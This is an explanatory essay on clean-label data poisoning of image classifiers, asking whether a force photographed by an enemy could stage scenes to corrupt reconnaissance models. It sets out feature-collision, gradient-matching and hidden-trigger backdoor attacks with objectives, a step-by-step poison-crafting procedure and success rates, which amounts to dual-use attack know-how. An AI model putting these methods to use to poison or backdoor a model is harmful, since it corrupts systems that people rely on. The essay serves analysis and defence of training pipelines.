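# Clean-label poisoning when the attacker stages the scene and the defender applies the labels

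## What the attacker controls when the enemy takes the pictures and applies the labels

Clean-label poisoning corrupts a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker gets some specially made examples into that data, each with the label an honest person would have given it. Someone who checks the labels finds nothing wrong, but the trained model makes errors that the attacker wanted.

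Computer scientists have studied these attacks mostly on picture files that the attacker can edit. Armed forces also train image-recognition models on reconnaissance photographs of their opponents, and some military writers have asked whether the photographed force could poison the training data. Here the attacker is the photographed force, which wants the model to fail, and the defender takes the pictures, labels them and trains the model. The attacker can park vehicles, repaint roofs and put up sheds, but has no access to the files, the labels or the training computers. How much the attacker can do depends on how the photographs are taken, processed and used in training.

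### How a model learns from labelled pictures

An image classifier turns a picture's pixels into a list of numbers, called features, and turns the features into a score for each class, such as truck, bus or building. In training, a program gives the model a labelled picture, measures how far the scores are from the label (the loss), and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times. Developers usually start with a backbone, the feature-computing part of a model already trained on a large general collection, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller labelled set for their own task. An object detector learns in much the same way but also draws a box around each object.

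Training favours anything in the pixels that goes along with the label "truck", which may include the ground the truck stands on. In *xView*, Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018) trained detectors on a large set of labelled satellite images. Planes, most of them photographed on runways, were among the best-detected classes. Small cars did worse than rarer objects, although only buildings are comparably numerous in the set. The best-detected classes were large objects against plain backgrounds. Nobody poisoned this dataset, but if regular surroundings help a model, an attacker who arranges the surroundings might mislead it while every label stays true.

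NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as controlling a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write a training set as N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of picture and label. The attacker adds pairs (T(xᵢ), y′ᵢ), where T alters the picture. The poisoning is clean-label if y′ᵢ = yᵢ, and dirty-label if y′ᵢ is a wrong label the attacker chose. The poison rate is the number of altered pictures divided by N, though some researchers divide by the size of a single class, which gives a much larger figure for the same attack.

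Dirty-label poisoning is simple. According to NIST, Gu and colleagues stamped a small patch on some training pictures in 2017 and changed their labels to a class they chose. The model then put other pictures with the patch into that class. An attacker who cannot change the labels can influence the model only through the pictures, and clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than dirty-label ones.

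Poisoning can do narrow or broad damage. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misjudge one chosen object or image and otherwise behave normally. Experimenters choose that image in advance, but a force on the ground would have to target a photograph that nobody has taken yet.

A backdoor is a fault that stays hidden until a chosen pattern or object, the trigger, comes into view. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the model processes later. An army may be well placed to meet this requirement, because the same force will probably be in front of the same sensors again and can bring the trigger along.

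Availability poisoning is meant to make the model perform badly across its whole task. NIST notes that ordinary performance measures usually expose it because accuracy drops so far. An attacker who stages scenes would struggle to cause a drop that large, because they supply only a small share of the training data.

### One photograph, from the ground to the field

The 2018 xView paper is the fullest public account of how overhead images become training data. Three of its eight authors worked at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aircraft imagery for the US government, but its object classes are civilian. The public information on military labelling consists of contracts, speeches and a few numbers, most of them about Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by training models to find objects in drone video. NGA took over Maven's geospatial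 side in 2023. The full terms of its present labelling contract are on a classified website, so using xView to describe current military practice is partly inference.

An attacker who parks a truck in a depot chooses its position, its colour and what is next to it, but no one controls the sun, haze or season.

The defender decides whether to photograph a staged scene. The xView team collected the coordinates of mines, ports and airfields from open databases and checked that satellite images covered them. The team then searched those images by hand for relevant objects, outlined the areas worth keeping and left out everything else. When several satellite passes covered an area, the team could pick one to vary the weather. Drone video may be recorded but never viewed. Allen (2017) wrote, as Maven's first models reached the field, that most of the military's sensor data disappeared without anyone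 looking at it. An attacker may draw the cameras by making a depot look interesting, but can't choose which frames the defender keeps.

The defender also processes the images, and the attacker sees none of the choices this involves. Each pixel in the xView images covers a 0.3-metre width of ground, so a seven-metre truck is about 23 pixels long. Before labelling, software corrected the images for terrain and viewing angle, merged a sharp grey image with a coarser colour one, and adjusted for the atmosphere. The team cut the result into one-kilometre squares, and into pieces 300 to 500 pixels wide for training. Detectors trained on pieces of several sizes scored 0.259 on mean average precision, the standard accuracy measure, against 0.146 for detectors trained on one size.

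The crowdsourced labelling was carefully controlled. Lam and colleagues had annotators work at one facility under written guidelines, each looking for a single general category. Annotators who could not tell whether a truck was a cargo truck or a utility truck used the general label "truck". They left out objects with less than about a fifth showing. A truck the attacker has made look odd may therefore get only the general label, or none. Annotators checked one another's work, supervisors checked for duplicates and gaps, and experts, including professional imagery analysts, labelled six sample squares from every batch as a standard. A batch passed if at least 75 percent of its boxes matched the experts' boxes and it contained at least 95 percent of the objects the experts had found.

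Even under that standard, the defender controls the labels but doesn't always get them right. *The Effects of Super-Resolution on Object Detection Performance in Satellite Imagery* (2018) reports many xView objects that labellers mislabelled or missed.

Maven's labels came from a more mixed workforce. In the Defense Department's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* (2017), the project's chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, called sorting and labelling the data "inherently governmental" work. Analysts and engineers cleaned the data, focusing at first on 38 classes of object, with support from a labelling company. Some early labelling was outsourced to crowd workers, and The Intercept (2019) reported that not all of them knew they were helping a military drone project.

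Labelling has since grown into an industry. NGA (2024) sought bids for a labelling contract called Sequoia, worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years, with Maven among the programmes it supports. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) reported that a start-up called Enabled Intelligence won it. In Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024), NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described labelling as a human identifying an object and then giving the model that identification in a form it can use. That description is already becoming outdated, because in August 2026 the contractor brought in a second company, Seekr, to build AI agents for labelling and quality checks, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*. The contractor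 puts its labelling accuracy at 95 percent. If software proposes labels and people approve them, a staged scene has to get past both the software and an analyst, which may make different mistakes.

Labels can also come from analysts' ordinary work. NGA aims to convert analysts' structured observations into labels, according to its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. In May 2025, Whitworth said the agency had also started to train commercial models on its own reporting (MeriTalk, 2025). A scene might therefore enter a model's training data because an analyst wrote it up, even if nobody picked it as a training example.

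Next the defender assembles the training set, and its size dilutes the attacker's images. According to Allen, Maven's first training sets took more than 150,000 individually labelled images, and the team hoped for a million within weeks. A shared pool that NGA (2025) runs for developers holds 1.4 million. If 150 photographs of staged scenes got through, they would make up 0.1 percent of 150,000 images and about 0.01 percent of the larger pool. The staged share could be much larger in a rare class. xView has only 149 examples of a truck carrying liquid, so fifteen staged ones among them would be about a tenth of the class. Even a labelled scene may not be used for training, since the xView team put about 59 percent of its objects in the training portion and held back the rest for validation and testing.

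A trained model still needs approval, which often takes a long time. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, complains that approval procedures freeze models and that secrecy rules keep developers from the images they need for retraining. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) explains that telling a T-72 tank from a T-90 takes fine-grained labels that someone must keep updating as adversaries modify equipment and practise deception. A scene staged today has no effect on a model that nobody retrains. The continuous labelling and retraining that she recommends would keep models current, but would presumably also let newly staged enemy scenes enter the training data more regularly.

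In the field, the model runs on photographs of new scenes, which the attacker again arranges. The attacker therefore controls the scenes used in training and in deployment, but not the photography, labeling or training itself. Fooling the model doesn't guarantee success, because Pierson reports that American analysts still rely heavily on scanning imagery by hand.

### Clean labels on altered pixels

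Clean-label research assumes that the attacker has no control over labels, a restriction NIST calls a "label limit." In NIST's example from computer security, malware authors can submit files to a threat-intelligence service, which labels them with antivirus software and may then train on them. An army photographed by its enemy is in a similar position, except that it can't choose the exact data the enemy receives, as a malware author can by writing every byte of a file. The army's truck reaches the enemy as a couple of dozen pixels from the enemy's own camera.

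Image researchers assume that the attacker can alter the training sample directly, as a malware author can. The "label-consistent" poisons that Abbasi and colleagues review leave the label intact and alter the picture with computed perturbations or synthetic imagery. The clean-label availability attacks that NIST describes add noise to training samples. MITRE's *Poison AI/ML Training Data*, a catalogue entry on attacks against space systems, likewise describes clean-label backdoors introduced through crafted examples, but it reports no incident.

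Let s be a scene, v the viewing conditions, and C the camera and processing, so that the photograph is x = C(s, v). A digital attacker starts from x and picks a new picture x′ directly, often under a perturbation budget ε of 8/255, which lets each pixel change by up to about 3 percent of the brightness scale. A staging attacker picks a new scene s′ and gets C(s′, v), but doesn't know v and much of C. Both leave the labels alone, so both count as clean-label, but the staging attacker is much more restricted because it can change only the scene. However, no budget limits the size of that change, so the staging attacker can repaint a whole roof as long as an analyst still calls it a roof.

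Decoys fit this scheme badly. When an analyst mistakes a dummy tank for a real one, the label is what any honest labeller would have written, but it is wrong about what is on the ground. The attacker has fooled the analyst, and the model learns the same mistake. Clean-label research deals with an attack that is harder to carry out, in which the analyst labels the images correctly and the model still learns something false.

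Researchers' usual assumptions about the attacker come from NIST and from Abbasi and colleagues. The powers of an attacker who stages the scene are inferred from how the xView and Maven teams handled images.

| Power | Attacker in digital papers | Scene-staging attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Edits the picture file directly | No access; changes paint, objects and positions |
| Choice of images | Picks which training pictures to alter or add | Picks the scene; the defender picks place, date and frame |
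| Labels | None in clean-label work, full control in dirty-label work | None, short of deceiving the analyst |
| Knowledge of the model | Anything from full knowledge to almost none; often a similar surrogate model | Almost none; perhaps a guess at a public backbone |
| Certainty of inclusion | Complete, since the experimenter puts the poison in the training set | None; collection, selection or labelling can drop the scene |
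| Poison rate | A setting in the experiment | Unknown, and mostly up to the defender |
| Scenes at time of use | Adds the trigger to test pictures | Can arrange real scenes again |
| Feedback | Measures the attack success rate on the trained model | No direct access to the model or its output |

### Three questions for a published result

A laboratory success counts as evidence about staging only if it passes three tests. The first is whether someone could make the change in the physical world. Placing an object beside a vehicle clearly passes. A perturbation with its own value for every pixel would need a surface that changes colour every 30 centimetres, aligned with a pixel grid the attacker has never seen. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, regards pixel noise as unrealistic against military data.

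The attacker's change to the scene must survive collection and labelling. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) reviews early work on physical attacks against overhead imagery, which identified two main obstacles, varying viewing angles and changes in the scene over time. Those attacks targeted models that had already been trained. In a poisoning attack, the defender must also select the altered images for training, and an analyst must still label them correctly.

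The photographed pattern would still have to alter the trained model, at whatever poison rate the defender's collection produces and in a model the attacker did not choose. Most digital experiments test only this step, and under easier conditions, because the experimenter puts the altered pixels into the training set at full strength. Field tests of printed patterns tend to omit this step. They may show that a pattern photographed from the air can fool a detector that is already trained, but nobody has trained a model on the photographs.

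## How feature collision lets a correctly labelled image change a model

The last layer of an image classifier uses only features, so it can put two pictures that look nothing alike in the same class if their features nearly match. In feature collision, the attacker alters a picture of one class until its features nearly match those of a picture from another class, while people still see the original subject. An honest labeller gives the altered picture its true label, and training on this labelled picture can make the model misclassify the other one.

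### The boundary between two classes

The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. The decision boundary is where two classes score the same. It is a straight line with two features and a flat plane with three. InceptionV3, a widely used backbone, computes 2,048 features, so its boundary is the same kind of flat surface in 2,048 dimensions. Training shifts and turns the boundary until the labelled pictures fall on the right sides of it. If the defender freezes the backbone and trains only the last layer, only the boundary can move, but training the whole network also changes the features of every picture.

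Features leave out most of the information in the pixels. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of photographs, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. A small network may reduce these 3,072 values to fewer than 200 features. Many different pictures must therefore have nearly the same features, and a program can search among them for one that also looks the way the attacker wants.

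### Building the poison

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, turned this search into an attack. The attacker picks a target image t, which the model should misjudge, and a base image b from the class the model should wrongly assign to it. A program then looks for the picture x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

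where f(x) stands for the features of x. The feature term, ‖f(x) − f(t)‖², is the squared distance between the features of x and those of the target, and making it small produces the collision. The pixel term, ‖x − b‖², measures how far the pixels of x have strayed from the base image. The number β sets the trade between them: a large β keeps x looking like b at the cost of a poorer match in features.

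The program starts from b and repeats two steps. It changes the pixels slightly to bring the image's features closer to the target's, then moves the pixels part of the way back towards b. It needs the backbone's weights to calculate the first step, but not the rest of the training data, and it does not change t.

If b shows a dog and t shows a fish, then x is the dog image with faint changes, and a labeller who writes "dog" is right. Even people looking for tampering rarely spot it. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an inspection study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86 percent of poisons of this general kind, about the rate expected by chance.

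Before training on the poison, the model would classify it as a fish. Training moves the boundary until the poison is on the dog side, and the target right beside it may end up there too. Because the target isn't in the training set, training doesn't correct this error. According to *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), the target must be closer to the poison than the poison is to the new boundary for the attack to succeed.

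### One poison in two dimensions

In an example with invented numbers, a backbone computes two features, u and v, and the defender has four training pictures, two of sheds and two of trucks. Training finds the line that separates the sheds from the trucks with the widest gap, and that line is u = 2. The model correctly classifies the target, an unusual truck at (3.2, 4), because its u value of 3.2 is more than 2.

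The attacker starts from a picture of a shed with features (0, 0). Its squared feature distance from the target is 3.2² + 4² = 26.24. The program changes the pixels until the features reach (3, 4), where the squared distance is only 0.04. If this shifts each of 3,072 colour values by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, the pixel term is about 0.31, and with β = 0.1 it adds 0.03. The total falls from 26.24 to about 0.07, and the picture still shows a shed.

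The labeller labels the image "shed" and the defender retrains the last layer. The old line would put this shed on the truck side. The line that leaves the widest gap between the two classes is now 4u − 3v = 5, with sheds where 4u − 3v is below 5 and trucks where it is above.

| Picture | Features (u, v) | Old model (u = 2) | 4u − 3v | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shed | (0, 0) | Shed | 0 | Shed |
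| Shed | (0, 2) | Shed | −6 | Shed |
| Truck | (4, 0) | Truck | 16 | Truck |
| Truck | (4, 2) | Truck | 10 | Truck |
| Poison, labelled "shed" | (3, 4) | Truck | 0 | Shed |
| Target, a truck | (3.2, 4) | Truck | 0.8 | Shed |

The line has turned by about 37 degrees, and the model now classifies the target as a shed while still getting all four original pictures right. The poison lies 1 unit from the new line and the target is only 0.2 units from the poison, so the condition for success holds. Another truck at (4, 3.2), about 1.3 units from the poison, would still be classified correctly. With only four other pictures, one poison moves the line far more than it would among thousands. A correctly labelled truck close to the target would have kept the line from turning so far.

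### The experiments of 2018

Shafahi and colleagues took InceptionV3, already trained on a large general collection of images, froze its backbone and retrained only the last layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different test picture as the target and a single poison image, about 0.06 percent of the training set. The model misclassified the target every time, with a median confidence of 99.6 percent in the wrong class. On average, the decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees, and accuracy on other pictures fell by 0.2 percentage points from 99.5 percent.

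"Poison Frogs" warns against expecting its 100 percent attack success rate elsewhere, because the last layer of its model had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training pictures (1,801). The layer could therefore fit every picture in the set, including a poison picture whose features were unusual for its label.

A single poison failed when the defender retrained the whole network. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a small network trained on CIFAR-10, with an airplane as the target and a frog as the base. Before retraining, the frog poison's features overlapped with the airplane's. Retraining changed the early layers so that the poison's features moved back among those of the other frogs, while the airplane's stayed in place and the decision boundary hardly moved. The collision had depended on a flaw in the early layers, and training on a correctly labelled example of that flaw corrected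 it.

To stop the network from separating the two pictures, the team blended a faint copy of the target into each base image, at 30 percent opacity, before running the search, a step they called watermarking. They also used about 50 poisons made from different base images, because it is harder for a network to learn features that separate the target from all of them at once. With 50 poisons, about 0.1 percent of the training set, the model classified a bird as a dog in roughly 60 percent of trials. It classified random airplanes as frogs 53 percent of the time, and the airplanes that the clean model was least sure of 70 percent of the time. The boundary again stayed in place while the target's features moved over to the frogs. In an illustrated example, the attack failed when any one of the watermark, the varied base images or the feature search was left out.

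### What later tests found

These early results have not held up well under other conditions. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, reran the whole-network attack in 100 trials with randomly chosen pictures and classes. The attack succeeded 92 percent of the time under conditions close to the original, more often than in 2018. They then changed parts of the set-up.

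| Conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Close to the original, with 50 poisons | 92% |
| Model pretrained with a more common training method and randomly flipped and cropped pictures | 51% |
| Backbone pretrained on a different collection | 16% |
| No pixel changed by more than 8/255 | 7% |
| Target picture flipped left to right | 7% |
| Poisons used against a different network | 4% |

The 2018 formula discourages large pixel changes but doesn't forbid them, so a poisoned image may no longer match its label. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a cat so distorted by the attack that a labeller would be unlikely to have called it a cat. When they capped the changes to keep the images looking natural, the attack lost most of its power.

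They also built a standard test with a frozen backbone and 2,500 training pictures, including 25 poisons, or 1 percent of the training set and a tenth of one class. Feature collision succeeded in 22 percent of trials when the attacker knew the backbone and 7 percent when the attacker did not, though an appendix table lists 16 and 3.5 percent. Against networks trained from scratch, it succeeded in about 1 percent of trials, even with 500 poisons.

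More recently, Han and colleagues found similar results in 20 trials at each of three perturbation budgets, with a known backbone and 500 poisons in CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. Feature collision's success rate rose from 15 percent at a budget of 8/255 to 35 percent at 22/255. A newer, related attack that surrounds the target with poisons in feature space reached 95 to 100 percent in the same trials, so the weakness is specific to plain feature collision and doesn't extend to clean-label poisoning in general.

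Success rates also vary widely between targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, sorted test pictures by how consistently clean models got them right during training. With a frozen backbone, feature collision succeeded on 28.4 percent of the least consistent pictures and 1.2 percent of the most consistent ones. If that carries over, a force would find it very hard to disguise its ordinary trucks this way. It would have better luck with an unusual vehicle, which the enemy's model might get wrong even without poisoning.

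### From pixels to a staged scene

An attacker who can only arrange scenes cannot exactly reproduce the x that the program computes. In the dog and fish test, the attack worked every time even when no pixel changed by more than 2 steps out of 255. A little haze would probably change the photograph by more than that, before any losses in the camera and processing. The larger changes that paint and objects allow might work better, since in the trials by Han and colleagues, success rose with the perturbation budget.

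Small image size may also make the attack harder. Shafahi and colleagues needed fewer rounds of the search when the base image had a higher resolution, presumably because the program had more pixels to adjust. A truck that is 23 pixels long in a satellite image is smaller than a CIFAR-10 picture.

The search also requires the defender's backbone, or something close to it. Images that collide in one network's features may not collide in another's, which explains the 4 percent in the table. Attackers can partly overcome this by building poisons that collide in several networks at once. When Schwarzschild and colleagues did this with 250 poisons, success against unseen networks rose from 17 to 69 percent. But 250 was a tenth of the training set and the size of a whole class, far more pictures than a photographed force could count on. If the defender starts from a public satellite-image model,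 the attacker may not have to guess the backbone.

The attacker would also have to aim at a photograph that the enemy has not taken yet, and a change of view can undo the attack. Flipping the target image left to right cut success from 92 to 7 percent, and a parked truck seen from above can point in any direction. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, tested this on photographs of a real car from many angles. They used gradient matching, a stronger method than feature collision, and poisons made for one view still mostly failed on the others. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) proposes aiming at several images of the target at once. A force could photograph its own vehicles from every side, which most attackers can't do with their targets, but it could not use the enemy's camera.

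### Could a physical object play the part of x?

No published experiment appears to have produced a feature collision by photographing a real object, having someone label it correctly and training a model on the result. The closest work, *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019), studies face recognition systems that add newly accepted photographs to the owner's stored record. The researchers simulated an intruder's glasses on photographs, without making them, and had a program choose colours that moved the intruder's features towards the owner's. The program optimised the feature term of the collision objective, but could change only the frames of the glasses and use only colours that a printer can produce. When the attacker knew the network, the system came to accept the intruder without glasses in over 70 percent of cases, after fewer than ten attempts to add a photograph.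 When the attacker did not know the network, the figure was around 15 percent.

This is good evidence that a printable pattern on part of an object can move its features a long way. It is weaker evidence for clean-label poisoning, because no person checked the labels. The system files photographs of the intruder under the owner's name, and a human labeller would have stopped the attack by correcting them.

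The glasses also had more room for a pattern, covering about 2,200 pixels of a 160-by-160 picture, while a whole truck seen from above at 0.3 metres per pixel covers fewer than 200. A roof 30 metres square covers 10,000 pixels at that resolution, so a building seems a better candidate than a vehicle if anyone could make a physical collision with a computed pattern. Nobody has tested this inference from picture sizes.

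Shafahi and colleagues suggest an approach that is easier to stage, in which the target object itself appears in the background of a correctly labelled picture, such as an airplane flying behind a frog. They present this only as an idea, for digital pictures with a single label each. Someone who labels a satellite image by drawing a box around every object would label the airplane too.

An object's features might also lie near another class without any computed pattern. A civilian truck might have the length, colour and outline of a missile launcher. An analyst who has sharper images or knows the depot would correctly label it "truck", but a backbone working from a couple of dozen pixels might still give it features close to a launcher's. If the defender trains only the last layer, the boundary could turn to put this truck on the correct side, causing the model to classify some real launchers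 as trucks. This follows from how the attack works, but the match would probably have to be very good. In the dog and fish test, the program aimed to bring the poison as close to its target as the two closest pictures in the training set were to each other. Correctly labelled launchers in the training set would also hold the boundary in place, so the idea looks most plausible for equipment that the defender has rarely photographed.

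Two studies have poisoned training data by altering the physical scene while leaving the labels correct, but neither relied on feature collision. *Bait and Switch* (2020) placed misleading cues where a self-driving system gathered its data, and *Mirage* (2026) planted a trigger in public space for laser scanners to record.

A lookalike truck might even help a defender who retrains the whole network. The single frog poison failed because retraining gave the network better features that separated the frog from the airplane. Similarly, a few correctly labelled trucks that resemble launchers would probably teach a model to distinguish the two.

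## How gradient matching poisons a model trained in full

Feature collision often fails when the defender retrains the whole network, because retraining changes the features. In later attacks, the attacker accounts for this by searching for small changes to the training pictures that will cause the retrained model to make the intended error.

### A problem inside a problem

Let θ stand for all of a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and let L(x, y; θ) be the loss when a model with those weights sees picture x with label y. The attacker adds a change Δᵢ to some of the N training pictures, keeping every pixel within the perturbation budget ε, and tries to minimise

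L(t, y_adv; θ*(Δ))

where t is the target picture and y_adv is the wrong class the attacker wants for it. The weights θ*(Δ) are the ones the defender ends up with after minimising the ordinary training loss

(1/N) Σ L(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

in which every label yᵢ is correct. This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one minimisation contains another. The defender solves the inner problem by training a model, and each set of changes the attacker considers leads to a different trained model.

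To solve the problem exactly, the attacker would need to know how a small change to each poisoned pixel alters the finished model. Calculating this means tracing the effect through every step of training, roughly 100,000 steps for a small research network, while rounding errors grow. Even then, poisons that fit one training run perfectly could fail in the next, because each run starts from random weights and uses the pictures in random order.

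### Looking two steps ahead

The first workable approximation came from Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, who traced only two steps of training. It relies on the gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. The program takes two such steps on data that include the poisons:

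θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇L_train(θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇L_train(θ₁)

Here ∇ means "gradient of" and α sets the step size. The program then measures the target's loss under the wrong label at θ₂, computes how each poisoned pixel contributed to that loss, and adjusts the pixels to lower it.

Poisons built on one network at one point in its training fit only that network at that point. The team therefore used 24 surrogate models, the attacker's stand-ins for the defender's model, each at a different stage of training. After each of 60 rounds of pixel changes, the team trained every surrogate a little further and reset those that had reached the last stage to new random weights.

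With poisons in 1 percent of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, between 40 and 90 percent of gradient-matching attacks succeeded on networks trained from scratch, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Feature collision never succeeded in the same test. Gradient matching must work differently, because its poisons' features did not overlap with the target's. With 0.5 percent of the pictures poisoned, more than 15 percent of gradient-matching attacks also succeeded on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on uploaded pictures without revealing how.

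In a variant that Huang and colleagues call self-concealment, the poisons and the target belong to the same class, so altered pictures of birds cause a model to misclassify another bird. A force would want much the same effect if the enemy filled its "truck" class with photographs of that force's trucks. The variant made models misclassify the target in 95 to 100 percent of trials, but the poisons made up 10 percent of the training set. In CIFAR-10, which has ten equal classes, that is as many pictures as the whole bird class.

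### Matching the direction of the push

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) soon introduced a simpler method that worked better. It starts from an attack that clean-label rules forbid, in which the attacker puts the target itself into the training set under the wrong label. Ordinary training would then teach the model the error. The mislabelled target would affect the model only through its gradient, so correctly labelled pictures with a similar gradient should have a similar effect.

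The lengths of gradients vary greatly during training, so the method matches only their direction. It minimises

B = 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

where g_t is the gradient for the target under the wrong label and g_p is the summed gradient for the poisons under their correct labels. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. B is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed.

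The search runs as follows:

1. Take a network already trained on clean pictures, hold its weights fixed and compute g_t.
2. Choose training pictures from the class the attacker wants the target to fall into, and add small random changes.
3. Shift, crop or flip the pictures at random, as the defender's training program probably will, and compute g_p.
4. Adjust the pixels to reduce B, and trim any change that exceeds ε.
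5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 250 rounds.
6. Run the search eight times from different random changes and keep the poisons with the lowest B.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the target is a truck the attacker wants the model to call a shed. The gradient for the truck under the label "shed" is (3, 4). All the numbers are invented. The last column estimates the effect of one training step of size 0.1 on pictures that are all correctly labelled "shed".

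| Training pictures | Gradient | Cosine with (3, 4) | B | Change in the loss for calling the truck a shed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sheds | (1, −2) | −0.45 | 1.45 | +0.5 |
| Poisoned sheds | (1, 1) | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.7 |
| Poisoned sheds with a longer gradient | (3, 3) | 0.99 | 0.01 | −2.1 |

The ordinary sheds make the error less likely and the poisoned ones make it more likely. In real training, the poisons are a small minority of the pictures, and their effect has to outweigh that of the clean ones over thousands of steps.

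Geiping and colleagues proved that if the angle between the overall training gradient and g_t stays below 90 degrees, and the steps are small enough, every training step reduces the loss for the wrong label. The search can't guarantee such an angle, because it matches gradients at one set of weights and training passes through many. But when the team measured the angle during training, its average cosine stayed positive in the poisoned model and turned negative in the clean one.

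The attack reached 90 percent success on ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, against 42.5 percent for the two-step method. By the team's count, it also took only about as much computation as a single training pass over the data, compared with nearly 9,000 passes for the older method. The new method could therefore handle ImageNet, with more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, in under four hours of graphics-processor time, using a public pretrained model as the surrogate.

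Step 3 was essential. When the defender shifted and flipped pictures during training and the attacker had not allowed for it, the attack's success rate fell from 100 to 32.5 percent. Allowing for it brought the rate back up to 91 percent. A photographed force would have to allow for changes in light, angle and processing, which are harder to simulate than a flip.

### Triggers that never appear in training

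These attacks make a model misclassify one picture, whereas a backdoor works on any picture that contains the trigger. In the simplest backdoors, the trigger is visible in the training pictures, where an analyst might notice it, but two methods leave it out of those pictures.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) adapted feature collision. The program pastes the trigger, a small coloured square, onto pictures of one class, say trucks. It then alters pictures of another class, say sheds, by at most 16/255 per pixel, so that their features approach those of the trucks with the square. In every round it uses new truck pictures and new positions for the square, and pairs each altered shed with the nearest of these trucks in feature space. The defender sees only sheds labelled "shed". After training, the attacker pastes the square onto a truck, and the model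 may call it a shed.

In two-class tests with a frozen backbone, Saha and colleagues added 100 poisons to 800 clean pictures of one class. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger fell from 98.7 to 43.7 percent, while accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 98 percent. The trigger was a square covering less than 2 percent of the picture. Doubling its width lowered accuracy on pictures with the trigger to 11.8 percent, and halving it raised accuracy to 63 percent. The attack also weakened when the defender retrained three layers instead of one, as expected of a method based on collision.

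Gradient matching removes the need for a fixed backbone. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) keeps the cosine formula but replaces g_t with the average gradient over many pictures that carry the trigger, all under the wrong label. The attack also poisons the pictures with the largest gradients, since these move the model most, and retrains the surrogate on the poisoned data several times during the search. Together, these two refinements raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 34 to 85 percent.

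The attack worked less often when the attacker did not know the defender's type of network. Poisons built on a single ResNet-18 worked about 30 percent of the time on other networks, and poisons built on several types at once worked 54 percent of the time on a type the attacker had left out. Results also varied widely between pairs of classes, from almost complete success to very little. Souri and colleagues caution that methods developed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may not work on other data.

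The next table gives the main results for networks trained from scratch. All the poisons come from one class, so you can calculate their share of that class from the number of classes.

| Attack | Pictures | Share of training set | Share of the poisoned class | ε | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 10% | 8/255, plus a slight colour shift | 40–90% |
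| Geiping and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 10% | 16/255 | 90% |
| Geiping and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.05% | About 50% | 8/255 | 80% |
| Souri and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 10% | 16/255 | 85% |
| Souri and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 10% | 8/255 | 37% |
| Souri and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 1% | 16/255 | 25% |
| Souri and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.05% | About 50% | 16/255 | 44% |

An attacker who alters only 0.05 percent of ImageNet's pictures, all from one of its thousand classes, has altered about half of that class. A photographed force could plausibly alter that much of a class only if the class were rare.

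### How much depends on the test

Like feature collision, other attacks depend heavily on the test conditions. Schwarzschild and colleagues got 69 percent success from the hidden-trigger attack under conditions close to the original ones. The success rate fell to 11 percent when they trained the model in a more usual way, with flipped and cropped pictures, and to 2 percent on a different type of network.

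They also questioned the poison rate, the usual measure of an attacker's effort, by holding it at 1 percent of the training set and varying the size of the set. The comparison included convex polytope, which surrounds the target with poisons in feature space, and a clean-label backdoor that adds a visible patch to slightly distorted pictures.

| Training pictures | Poisons | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor with patch | Hidden trigger |
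|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

As the training set grew, the convex polytope attack became much weaker and the patch backdoor much stronger. Even a force that knew it had supplied 1 percent of the enemy's training pictures could not tell from that figure how likely an attack was to succeed.

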